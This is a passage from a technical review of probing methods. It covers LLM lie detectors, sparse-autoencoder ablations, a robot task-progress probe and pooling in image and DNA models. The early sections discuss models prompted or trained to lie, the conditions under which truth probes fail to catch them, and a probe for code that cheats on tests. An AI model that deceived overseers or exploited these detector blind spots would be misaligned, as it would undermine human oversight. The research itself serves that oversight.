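| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% | 93% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 60% | 97% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% | 95% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% | 89% | 61% |

Long and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the model's answer in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes were accurate under all three prompts from about the middle layers onward. They suggest that the model preserves the facts and reverses its answer in later layers. That may be right, but they fitted a new probe for each prompt, so the probe's weights could have changed along with the instruction. When a model lies reliably, a truth probe with its sign reversed also predicts the model's answer. For affirmative statements in Gemma, reversing the sign would alone give 84% accuracy.

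Putting even a neutral question before a statement can change the direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes to bare statements and to the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the weight vectors of the two kinds of probe were almost perpendicular in some layers. Probes fitted to bare statements also lost much of their accuracy in some layers when the question was present.

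In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used a harder test. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the probes had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. In that comparison, a probe can't succeed just by detecting the persona.

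In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared prompted lying with lying that models learned in training. Across 31 models prompted to lie, four detectors, two of them activation probes, did better on more capable models. The activation probes and a detector based on token probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to lie. The fourth detector, a language model that read the models' written reasoning, still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models. Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed, which favoured this detector.

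### Sparse autoencoders

A truth direction has thousands of components, and only some of what it reads may matter to the model's answer. One way to divide it into parts is to use a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the activation as a sum of a few learned directions:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + constant.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is its amount in this activation. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with most of the fᵢ equal to zero. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, for example, the activation has 3,584 components and the autoencoder has 16,384 directions. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each corresponds to a recognisable property, although the training does not guarantee it. A probe's readout is then the sum of the contributions fᵢ(w·dᵢ), a constant, and a term from the reconstruction error.

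Long and colleagues used these features to find where instructions change the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features active under the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15, while those active under the honest and neutral prompts stayed similar. This comparison does not identify which features affect the answer.

### Removing parts of the truth direction

*Decodability is Not Causality* tested which features matter to both the probe and the answer. Gemma-2-9B was given 1,600 affirmative and negated statements and instructed to answer falsely. The probe, t_G, was fitted at layer 20 to the activation just before the answer. It separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, although only 40% of the model's answers were correct in a sample of 800, so the readout could track truth even when the answers did not.

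The experimenters ranked the autoencoder's features by their alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how much a small change in each feature would affect the answer. The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200. Random rankings would share about 0.6 and 2.4, so the overlap was small but well above chance.

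They then removed three sets of features from the activation and let the model finish. Shared features ranked highly for both alignment with the probe and effect on the answer, probe-only features ranked highly for alignment alone, and random features served as a control. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The probe's readout changed more when probe-only features were removed (a relative change of 0.24) than when shared features were removed (0.05).

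Both differences result partly from how the features were selected. Shared features had to score highly for their estimated effect on the answer, while the probe-only set excluded features that did. The probe-only set also came from the top of the alignment list. With an overlap of about 12%, finding 16 shared features requires going down to about 130th place on each list, where alignment with the probe is weaker. When the experimenters chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the flip rates were closer, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

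A comparison of five sets of 16 features, over five resamples of the data, gives a fuller picture.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in readout |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the readout | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features with the largest estimated effects on the answer flipped only 5.4% of answers, so selecting for estimated effect cannot explain the whole advantage of the shared features. The paper suggests that shared features do better because they are both active and aligned, but neither ranking accounts for how active a feature is, and the gradient ranking correlated only weakly (0.07) with average activity.

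The first row of the table is more informative. The experimenters chose its 16 features by fitting a sparse set of weights to reproduce the probe's readout from the contributions fᵢ(w·dᵢ). This method accounts for how strongly each feature fires and does not use the model's answer. Only three of these features were also among the 16 most aligned with the probe, yet the set flipped almost three times as many answers as the 16 most aligned features did, close to the 18.1% flipped by removing all of t_G.

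Alignment was a poor guide because a feature can point along w but rarely activate, so removing it does almost nothing. The features that contributed most to the readout also had the largest effect on the answer, so these results do not support a general split between the features the probe reads and those the model uses. Some of that effect may come from the size of the change, since the method favours strongly active features and removing them probably disturbs the activation more.

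Most flips went from "True" to "False". In one test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features caused 86 flips in that direction and 4 in the other. The paper treats this consistency as a sign that the features control the answer. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation, so far more answers could flip to "False". The flip rates were 12% for "True" answers and 4% for "False" ones, a much smaller imbalance than in the raw counts.

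The ablation did not make the model more honest either, as the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. If half of the statements were true, the original counts imply that before the ablation the model answered "True" to almost all the false statements and about four-fifths of the true ones. It was therefore lying about the false statements but usually ignoring the instruction to lie about the true ones. The ablation removed evidence for "True", which mostly turned correct answers about true statements into lies.

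The effect also varied by topic and polarity. In a balanced sample, removing shared features flipped 24% of answers to affirmative statements about Spanish translations and 13% of answers to negated ones. For classes of animals, it flipped none of the answers to affirmative statements but 14% of those to negated ones. A model may still use a feature when the flip rate is low, because a real change can be too small to flip an answer with a large margin, and ablation can be incomplete.

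The experimenters chose t_G over a logistic probe because the logistic probe's most important features depended on the strength of its penalty. The probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every setting, but of the features that ranked in the top 30 with either no penalty or the strongest one, only 7% ranked there in both cases.

This kind of analysis also fails if the autoencoder does not capture what the probe reads. The experimenters found this with a probe in Qwen3-8B for code that cheats on visible tests. The probe's average readout was 3.84 on the real activations but 1.00 on the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the autoencoder missed 74% of it. Removing the 50 features that best explained the readout flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructed activations but only 2.1% on real ones.

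## Robot task progress: a probe that ignores the instruction

A robot that follows written commands receives camera images and an instruction, so an experimenter can edit one and keep the other fixed. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this with a probe that predicts how much of a task is left, in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They studied π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the company Physical Intelligence. An image encoder turns three camera views into tokens, an 18-layer Gemma language model processes them with the instruction, and a smaller network produces the arm's movements. The researchers used a version fine-tuned on 5,000 demonstrations from VLABench, a simulated benchmark with ten tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate.

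For a demonstration of T steps, they define task progress at step t as

τ = 1 − t/T.

Despite the name, this is the fraction of the demonstration that remains. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the robot finishes.

### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

Bhardwaj and colleagues separate three claims about a property ζ, including weak and strong decodability. The property is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it well on new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, stays accurate when an edit changes the property. In their example, a probe should read the height of whichever object the instruction names. If every training instruction names a red mug, the probe could learn the height of the red mug instead, and changing the instruction to name a blue bowl would expose this. Strong decodability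 is close to tracking, but it covers only target edits, so a probe could meet this standard and still respond to a nuisance.

Steerability concerns use. Suppose an edit to the input would change the property from ζ to ζ′. The experimenter keeps the original input and shifts the activation instead:

h + ((ζ′ − ζ)/‖w‖²) w.

Since w·w = ‖w‖², the readout changes by exactly ζ′ − ζ. The property is steerable if the model then acts as it would have on the edited input.

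### Swapping the named object

The researchers fitted a probe at each layer to activations averaged over tokens. The probes predicted progress best in the first few Gemma layers, and the layer-0 probe reached an R² of 0.95. Probes did clearly worse on PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0.5 is built on, than on π0.5 before fine-tuning, so most of the signal probably comes from training on robot data.

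They then took the same moments from the demonstrations and changed the object in the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate". The images and the arm's position stayed the same. The robot in the demonstration never touches the apple, so the readout should stay near 1. Instead it fell almost exactly as it had under the original instruction.

The choice of layer may be enough to explain this. In the paper's notation, layer 0 is the activation that enters Gemma, before Gemma has combined the words with the images. If the probe reads that activation, averaged over n tokens, its readout is a sum of separate contributions from image tokens and word tokens. Swapping the fruit changes it by

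w·(h_apple − h_pear)/n,

which is the same at every moment of the demonstration. The correct change is 0 at the start, when neither fruit has moved, and 1 at the end, when only the pear is on the plate. No linear probe on this average could produce both, however it was trained.

### Training on swapped instructions

Bhardwaj and colleagues next trained a probe at layer 10, where Gemma has had a chance to combine the two inputs. They paired each activation h with the activation h′ for the same moment under a swapped instruction, and labelled every swapped example 1, for no progress. Simply adding these examples to the training data barely separated the two instructions. They therefore added a penalty on each pair,

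max(0, m(t) + s(h) − s(h′))²,

where s is the linear readout. The penalty disappears only when the swapped instruction's readout is higher by at least m(t), a margin that grows from 0.5 at the start of the demonstration to 2.5 at the end. A second term kept the readout, after the logistic curve σ, close to the progress labels.

The new probe did respond to the swap. Its output stayed near 1 under the wrong instruction and fell under the right one. However, its R² on ordinary inputs was only 0.33. The researchers attribute the drop in R² to the rough labels and to progress being harder to read at layer 10.

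When they repeated the training at every layer, probes at layers 0 to 4 did not respond to the swap and had an R² below 0. This is expected if a probe can't tell the two instructions apart, because it must then give one output for two labels, τ and 1. The halfway value, (1 + τ)/2, has an R² of exactly 0 if τ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and giving more weight to the swapped examples makes R² negative. From about layer 6 to the second-to-last layer, the probes' outputs for the two instructions differed by about 0.30 on average.

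The paper concludes that progress is strongly decodable, but its definition of strong decodability requires the same probe to work on edited inputs without retraining. The layer-0 probe failed that test, and the layer-10 probe passed only after training on the same type of edit. Once the training data include swapped instructions, testing the probe on new examples of them is a test of weak decodability.

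A probe could also fit the constant label by combining the old visual signal with a detector for a mismatch between the instruction and the scene. If a mismatch adds a large amount to s, the logistic curve holds the output near 1 whatever the robot has done. The two explanations make different predictions for other instructions. Suppose the robot is halfway through the original task and has just lifted the pear.

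| Instruction | Output if the probe reads progress | Output if it reads visual stage plus mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the pear onto the plate" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Put the apple onto the plate" | 1 | 1 |
| "Pick up the pear" | 0 | 0.5 |

The paper reports only swaps of the second kind. An edit like the third would change the goal without changing the object. A placebo edit, such as replacing "put" with "place", would also help, because a mismatch detector might respond to any unfamiliar wording. The growing gap between the two instructions during a demonstration can't settle the question either, because the probe is trained with the margin m(t) to produce that gap.

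### A policy that also ignores the noun

The robot's behaviour makes it harder to tell which probe is right. When Bhardwaj and colleagues let π0.5 act on a swapped instruction, it reached for the original fruit in all 10 runs. When they kept the instruction but switched the positions of the named fruit and another, it grasped the named fruit in only 3 of 18 runs and reached for the old location in the other 15. They conclude that the policy had memorised the layout of the training scenes.

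The layer-0 readout therefore describes what this robot is doing better than the retrained readout does, but the retrained readout is closer to what a user would want to know, whether the robot has made progress on the task it was given. Layer 10 evidently holds some information about the noun, because the probe could separate the two instructions, but that information did not change which fruit the robot reached for. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a similar gap in VLAs. The link between language and scene was more than 99% decodable with its probes, and it attributes the fault to the later pathway that produces actions.

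Other experiments suggest that π0.5 does use some parts of an instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, edited instructions from another benchmark, LIBERO, and replaced activations in the part of the model that generates actions. Naming an object that was not in the scene had little effect, while reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", or deleting the instruction had a larger effect. The size of these effects at each layer is uncertain because they estimated it from gradients, and for π0.5 those estimates correlated at only 0.09 with the exact effects of replacing activations.

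How much π0.5 depends on language also varies with the tasks. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 instructions for the wrong task and found that all of its success on one of four sets of LIBERO tasks depended on the instruction. That was also the only set where rewording the instruction made it less successful. The ignored fruit may therefore be more a result of fine-tuning on VLABench than a general property of π0.5.

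### Injecting progress

To test whether they could steer the model, Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to advance it by a fifth of the demonstration, which corresponds to lowering τ by 0.2. They shifted the layer-0 activation along the layer-0 probe's weights, then read progress at each later layer with that layer's own probe. The later readouts did not change. The researchers also made five injections in each of five demonstrations and compared the resulting actions with the demonstrator's actions from the later moment. The actions after injection remained far from the demonstrator's, whereas the baseline distance for the policy without injection was near zero.

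The paper concludes that progress is not steerable, but acknowledges that it tested only one direction, one layer and one size of shift. That shift, along the probe weights w, was also the shortest vector that changes the readout by 0.2. A real image from later in the task changes the activation in many other ways. Pushing along probe weights can also fail because those weights serve partly to cancel noise.

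The unchanged readouts at later layers are also hard to interpret. Each Gemma layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so an injected vector u remains in the sum unless later layers cancel it. Its direct effect on the readout at layer j is wⱼ·u, where wⱼ is the probe's weight vector at that layer. If wⱼ is nearly perpendicular to the probe's layer-0 weights, the readout hardly changes even though u is still present.

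The target for the actions was also hard to meet. The right movement depends on where the arm and the fruit are, and the cameras still showed them in their earlier positions. A network could use progress, for example to decide when to open the gripper, without copying a movement that starts from somewhere else. A weaker test would check whether the injection changes the actions in any consistent way.

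The same kind of shift has worked for other properties of π0.5. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to features of the robot's behaviour and pushed activations along the probe weights just far enough to bring the readout into a chosen range. This raised the share of runs in which the robot grasped a wine bottle by its base from 28% to 73% in simulation, and the share in which it took a coffee mug by the handle from 14% to 74% on a real robot. In two related models, stronger pushes generally changed movement more, and pushes in later layers had weaker effects. These results show that a push along probe weights can control π0.5, so a single failure at layer 0 is weak evidence that progress can't be steered. However, these probes predicted what the robot would do, which may be easier to steer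 than its position in a task.

### An alarm for stalled robots

The layer-0 readout proved useful even though it ignored the instruction. Bhardwaj and colleagues built an alarm that compares it with the progress expected from the clock:

V(t) = readout − (1 − t/T̄),

where T̄ is the average time the task takes. If the robot stalls, the readout stops falling while the expected value continues to fall, so V rises. The alarm sounds when V passes a threshold.

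This works only if the readout reflects more than elapsed time, even though τ is defined by time. The model receives no step count, so a probe has to infer the stage of the task from the images and the arm's position. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, controlled for time more directly. Their linear probes predicted a score that was 0 throughout failed runs and rose towards 1 as successful runs neared completion. They then compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step, so elapsed time could not separate them. Probes on π0.5 ranked about 92% of these pairs correctly. This result concerns a success score, not τ, but it shows that a linear probe can use π0.5's activations to distinguish runs that have lasted equally long.

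Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the alarm by adding noise, blur, a colour shift or black patches to the camera images partway through a run. They compared it with *SAFE* (2025), a method that trains a small neural network on a VLA's activations to detect failure. The alarm needed only normal demonstrations, while the SAFE detectors were also trained on disturbed runs. The table gives AUROCs for tasks or types of disturbance that were not in the SAFE detectors' training data. Each run's score is the highest score across its planning steps.

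| Detector | New tasks, each step | New tasks, whole run | New disturbances, each step | New disturbances, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress readout | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.871 | 0.960 |
| *SAFE*, feed-forward network | 0.935 | 0.917 | 0.844 | 0.894 |
| *SAFE*, recurrent network | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.641 | 0.857 |

The whole-run scores may partly reflect how long each run lasted. If the readout were stuck at a constant c, V would be c − 1 + t/T̄, and its highest value would depend only on the run's length relative to the average. Run length alone can detect failure when successful runs stop early and failed ones continue to a time limit. *SAFE* notes that a step counter would be a perfect detector on LIBERO for this reason, and its evaluation there cuts all runs of a task to the same length.

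*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the effect can be. On one task, a clock with no access to the robot's sensors had a balanced accuracy of 0.971 (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes), against 0.712 for an established failure detector. In 816 new episodes with another robot model, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965. Bhardwaj and colleagues let disturbed runs continue until the episode ended and reported no clock-only baseline, so the readout's contribution to the 0.960 is unknown.

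The disturbances also alter the images that the probe reads. At single planning steps, the alarm's AUROC was 0.994 for blur and 0.938 for noise, but 0.802 for black patches and 0.750 for colour shifts. The researchers suggest that the robot can often continue its task despite patches or colour shifts. Blur and noise may also distort the readout directly, before the robot has fallen behind. Applying the probe to clean images of the same disturbed runs would separate this distortion from the robot's loss of progress.

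An operator could still want this alarm, since corrupted images and stalled arms are worth detecting. But it would miss a robot that competently does the wrong task. If a user asks for the peach and the robot puts the pear on the plate in the usual time, the layer-0 readout falls as expected and V stays near zero.

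## Images and DNA: edits whose effect is averaged away or sits elsewhere

The robot probe at layer 0 read the average of all image and word tokens, and no choice of probe weights could make it respond correctly to a change of noun. Averaging, also called pooling, dilutes the effect of any edit that changes only a small part of the input, such as one object in a picture or one letter in a DNA sequence. Reading a single position avoids this, but the count or category may be easy to read at one position while the network relies on another.

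### How averaging shrinks a change

Suppose an input has n positions and an edit changes the activation at position i by Δhᵢ. If a probe with weights w reads the average over all positions, its readout changes by

(1/n) Σ w·Δhᵢ.

An edit that changes one position therefore moves this readout only 1/n as far as it would move a readout at that position alone. A background edit can change many positions at once. The table shows example changes in w·h for a picture divided into 100 patches.

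| Edit | Patches changed | Change at each | Change in the average | Change at the object's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Background, all in the same direction | 50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Background, random signs | 50 | 0.1 | about 0.007 | 0 |

In the second row, each patch changes a tenth as much as the object's patch did, but the average moves five times as far.

A probe can undo the division by 100 by multiplying its weights by 100, but this also multiplies the effect of everything else in the picture. If every patch adds independent noise of the same size, averaging over n patches divides the noise by √n and the object's signal by n, so the signal becomes √n times weaker relative to the noise. A probe can sometimes cancel the background if its weights are perpendicular to the changes the background causes, as the readout at 84 degrees did. This fails when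 the background contains the same feature as the target, such as a second red object, because both move the average in the same direction.

### One object in a crowded picture

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, measured these effects in SigLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. SigLIP computes one activation for each of 729 image patches. In the main task, each picture contains a target among 10 to 50 other objects. The target is a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, and the probe has to classify its combination of shape and color.

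A target edit swaps the target's colour or shape with that of another object, so the picture keeps the same number of objects of each colour and shape. A nuisance edit redraws everything except the target. The researchers divided the response to one by the response to the other:

ratio = variance of the pooled vector across nuisance edits / mean squared change under target edits.

They computed this for four ways of pooling, after rescaling each component of the pooled vector to the same spread. The first two, the plain average and SigLIP's built-in summary vector, cover the whole picture. The foveated readout, named after the part of the retina with the sharpest vision, takes a weighted average of the patches. Each patch's score is the product of its normalised activation and a learned vector q, and the scores are converted into weights that add up to 1. The researchers trained q together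 with the probe, without using the target's location. The last readout averages only the patches that overlap the target, so it requires knowing the target's location. The table gives results with linear probes.

| Readout | Ratio, 10–19 other objects | Ratio, 40 or more | Original and edited picture both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all patches | 6.97 | 15.40 | 2.8% |
| Built-in summary | 7.10 | 14.96 | 2.8% |
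| Foveated | 0.31 | 0.30 | 94.1% |
| Target's patches only | 0.29 | 0.40 | 99.3% |

Probes with a hidden layer did about the same, with 3.5% for the plain average and 93.5% for the foveated readout. SigLIP's patches therefore contain the answer, and the failure comes from the pooling.

The ratio uses squared distances, and the squared distance between two random draws is on average twice their variance. A ratio of 15.4 therefore means that a nuisance edit moves the pooled average about 5.5 times as far as a target edit. This is partly because a nuisance edit redraws dozens of objects, while a target edit alters only a few. The comparison between readouts is fairer because all of them were tested on the same edits. The ratio describes the whole pooled vector, but a linear probe reads only one direction in it for each class. A high ratio would be harmless if nuisance edits barely moved the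 vector along that direction, so the accuracy figures are needed as well.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution, but a shortcut was also available to the probes. Every picture contained one to three decoys with the target's shape in another colour, and one to three with the target's colour in another shape, so counting shapes and colours over the whole picture gave good evidence about the target. The linear probe on the plain average was correct for 63% of the pictures with the fewest objects and 40% of those with the most, compared with 17% for guessing. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 62% as the number of same-shape decoys increased from one to three, and fell from 61% to 40% as the number of decoys with the other target shape increased from one to three. A probe that counts can't respond to a target edit that keeps every count fixed. If each patch encoded colour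 and shape separately, such an edit would change two objects in opposite ways and leave the average unchanged.

A second task removes this complication. All objects are black, there are no decoys, and the target edit only turns a circle into a triangle or the reverse. The linear probe on the plain average got both pictures right in 52% of pairs, against 25% for guessing and 94% for the foveated readout. Dilution alone therefore lowers accuracy considerably, but the average keeps some of the change when nothing cancels it.

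The third task paired photographs of two objects of the same kind with a question about each object, such as the colour of the upper animal and the colour of the lower one. The linear probe received the pooled image vector and a vector for the question. Like the robot probe's readout, its score for each colour adds separate contributions from the image and the words, so the image's contribution can't depend on which animal the question is about. With a plain average of the patches, the probe answered both questions correctly in 1.8% of pairs, no better than a probe given only the question (2.8%). Weighting the patches according to the question raised this to 16.2%. A readout given the object's location reached 31.5%. The paper's appendix describes that readout as cropping and enlarging the object before encoding. If so, the 31.5% does not measure what the original patches contain.

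### One letter of DNA

Genomic language models learn from DNA sequences as ordinary language models learn from text. In *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026) fitted probes to five of them and compared the results with fine-tuned models. For promoters, where a cell starts copying a gene, the probes recovered 95% to 100% of the fine-tuned score. For splice sites, where the cell cuts the copied RNA, they recovered 60% to 88% on average. In the most closely matched comparison, with DNABERT-2, a probe on the frozen model scored 94.8 on promoters, and the fine-tuned model scored 97.2. On splice sites, the probe scored 49.6 and the fine-tuned model 95.3.

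The researchers tested how the splice-site probes responded to small edits by replacing each letter of a sequence in turn with each of the three alternatives and recording the change in the probe's prediction. They compared a plain average over all tokens with an average over the five tokens with the longest activation vectors. In both models, the top-five readout was 1.24 times as sensitive as the plain average. Its predictions changed by 0.052 in DNABERT-2 and 0.071 in the Nucleotide Transformer, so those from the plain average must have changed by about 0.042 and 0.058.

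Averaging over five tokens instead of all of them might seem to promise a much larger gain. But if a mutation changes only its own token, the top-five average changes by a fifth of the token's change when that token is among the five, and not at all otherwise. Averaged over all n positions, this comes to

(5/n) × (1/5) = 1/n,

the same as for the plain average. Choosing tokens by length mostly concentrates the readout's sensitivity in a few places. To respond more strongly to the mutations that matter, a readout has to choose tokens by their relevance to the task, as the foveated readout did.

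Different pooling did not close the gap on splice sites either. With HyenaDNA, weighting tokens by their length gave a score of 0.5243, compared with 0.5240 for the plain average. Datta and colleagues conclude that averaging does not fully explain the gap. Their fine-tuning result supports this, because the fine-tuned DNABERT-2 used the same plain average and the same type of classifier as the frozen one. Averaging can therefore give a high score if the network has learned to make the relevant signal large or to copy it to many tokens. It remains unclear how much of the signal the frozen models contain, because none of the readouts learned which tokens to weight.

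Identifying disease-causing mutations is a harder test, since the probe has to tell a harmful single-letter change from a harmless one. Datta and colleagues gave their probes the pooled vectors from before and after the mutation and the difference between them. The probe scored 0.73 with DNABERT-2, just below the fine-tuned model's 0.74, but only 0.55 with HyenaDNA.

In *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, Cho, Kim and Kim measured the length of the change in the activation at the mutated token for 8,008 single-letter variants from the medical database ClinVar. In one version of the Nucleotide Transformer, this single number from a middle layer had an AUROC 0.049 higher than a baseline that used all 1,024 components of the pooled last layer. In Evo 2, the pooled activations were competitive with the local measurements, so pooling hides mutations more in some models than in others. The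 signal can also be weak before pooling. *Tokenization to Transfer* evaluated seven genomic models and found that both their embeddings and the probabilities they gave to sequences had limited sensitivity to known clinical mutations.

Promoters probably remain detectable after pooling because the evidence for them is spread along the sequence. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) points out that many of the tasks used to assess these models depend on short motifs and the proportions of the four DNA letters, so it compares the models' embeddings with simple counts of six-letter strings. Averaging preserves such proportions well, so a probe that relied on them could score highly on promoters and still hardly respond when one important letter changes.

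### Where a counting network holds the count

Even when a probe reads the right token, the network may not use what the probe finds there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares what a probe can find in each token with what the network uses. The network is a vision transformer, which processes image patches as a language model processes words. Huang and Chang fine-tuned it to count black squares and rectangles, from 1 to 10, until it made no errors. Besides the patch tokens, the network has a CLS token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image and gathers information from all the patches. The final classifier reads only the CLS token.

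The basic experiment uses two images, an original with a square and a rectangle and an altered one with only the square. The researchers copied the whole activation of one token from one image's run into the other's, at one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed between 1 and 2. They also fitted linear probes that predict the count from a single token. The network has 12 layers, and the results fall into three stages.

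| Layers | Count readable from object tokens | Copying an object token changes the answer | Count readable from CLS | Copying CLS changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Poorly | Yes, for the rectangle | Poorly | No |
| Middle | Partly, improving with depth | Yes, for the square | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Final | Over 90% accuracy | No | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

The early result is expected, since copying the rectangle's token is much like drawing the rectangle into the other image. The middle result is more surprising because the square is in both images, yet copying its token from the two-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. The square's token must therefore hold some information about the rest of the image by that stage, and the network uses it.

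That information is incomplete. In an image reduced from three objects to one rectangle, copying the rectangle's token from the original at layers 7 and 8 (numbered from 0) raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. In an image reduced from four objects to one, copying the rectangle's token raised the answer to 2 at layers 6 to 8 and had no effect from layer 9 onward. Also copying one square's token raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but no combination with two squares' tokens restored the full count of 4. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern across 20 pairs of images.

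This helps explain how a token can affect the answer and still decode poorly. The probe had to predict the exact count from one token, while the copying experiment only had to push the answer from 1 to 2, for which a partial count is enough. The probes were also trained on only 750 images, with one token of each kind sampled per image, so each probe had fewer examples than the 768 components of an activation. Overfitting may therefore have lowered the scores for object tokens, although the CLS probe scored above 90% with the same number of examples.

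The opposite mismatch is easier to explain. Changing an object token after the last layer can't affect the answer because the classifier doesn't use that token. Huang and Chang suggest that a count copied into the CLS token in the middle layers is outweighed by new information that later layers add from the object tokens.

Copying a whole token can show that the network uses that token, which is a weaker claim than that it uses the probe's direction. The same limit applies to *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which used linear probes to find number information in a model's image encoder. The experiment then hid the tokens of one to five black stones from the attention computation, on the reasoning that the model's count should fall by the same number. The paper treats this test as evidence that the model counts using the features the probes found.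 But hiding a stone's token removes everything about that stone, so the count should fall whichever of its features the model uses.

### Removing a direction or training on edited images

A network can also encode a property in more than one direction at the same position. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) found this in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* while trying to repair probes that relied on a nuisance. In one task, the label was the brightness of a small square and the nuisance was the brightness of the background. In the other, the label was blond hair in photographs of faces and the nuisance was the person's sex. In both tasks, the nuisance predicted the label in 98% of the training images.

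The researchers tried two repairs on linear probes that read a frozen image encoder. The first removes the nuisance's direction and refits the probe. The second uses input edits. It shifts an image's activation along one direction, and a generative model turns the result into a new image, such as the same face with the sex changed. A classifier trained on unbiased data checks which edits left the true label unchanged. Those images are added to the training set with their original labels, which trains the probe not to depend on the nuisance.

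They measured success as the share of the remaining error that a repair removed:

gain = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / (100% − old accuracy).

Accuracy here is the average over all combinations of label and nuisance. Gains are measured as the share of error removed, so a rise from 60% to 80% is a gain of 50%.

| Repair | Gain, squares | Gain, faces |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the nuisance direction | 53.4% | 22.6% |
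| Train on edited images | 84.7% | 70.6% |

Bender and colleagues attribute the difference to redundant encoding. They say an image model spreads a concept over several directions, so the probe can still use the others after one is removed. Editing the image avoids this problem because the encoder processes the edited image from scratch, so its activation changes in every direction that responds to the edit. The result for squares is notable because the researchers had trained that encoder to predict the brightness of both the square and the background, which should make each easy to read linearly.

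A slightly wrong direction could produce a similar result even without redundancy. The researchers fitted directions to the labelled attributes and required them to be perpendicular. Suppose the encoder's real directions for blond hair and for sex are equally strong and 60 degrees apart. In data where the two attributes are uncorrelated, each fitted direction would be 15 degrees off. Removing the fitted direction for sex would leave sin 15°, or 26%, of the length of the real one. Because sex predicts hair colour in 98% of the training images, the refitted probe could improve its training accuracy by giving that remainder a large weight.

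The two repairs also used different data. Training on edited images added as many as 800 new examples, screened by a classifier that had never seen the biased data, while the ablation used only the biased images. The comparison uses a single run of each repair, but repeated runs of the image-editing repair on another type of classifier varied by only about 2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 31 and 48 points. To tell whether the nuisance is encoded redundantly or the removed direction was badly estimated, one would fit a new probe for the nuisance after the ablation, as in later experiments on parity and bracket depth. One would then compare the result with what remains when the removed direction is the exact difference of class means.

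## Belief states and birth years: how the fitting method decides which direction a probe finds

A test along a direction may fail because of how the researcher estimated the direction. Emneby and colleagues isolated this problem by fitting several linear probes to predict the same property from the same activations, varying only how heavily the fitting method penalised large weights. The most accurate probes pointed along directions with almost no effect on the network's output, while less accurate ones pointed along directions with a clear effect.

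### Two networks with known answers

The first network is a small transformer with four layers and 64 components per activation. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict sequences of the letters A, B and C generated by a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. At each step, the Markov model stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that belongs to the resulting state with probability 0.85, and each other letter with probability 0.075.

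An observer who sees only the letters can't know the current state but can work out a probability for each one. These three probabilities are the belief state, and they are all an ideal predictor needs. Before any letters the belief state is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and after a single A it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a letter's state has probability b in the belief state, that letter comes next with probability 0.114 + 0.659b, so after one A the chance of another is 67%.

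Shai and colleagues found that a least-squares probe recovered the belief from the activations, including the fractal pattern that the beliefs form when plotted in a triangle. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe could do no better than output the centre of the triangle. They did not test whether the network uses the directions they found. Emneby and colleagues ran the same network on all 9,840 sequences of one to eight letters.

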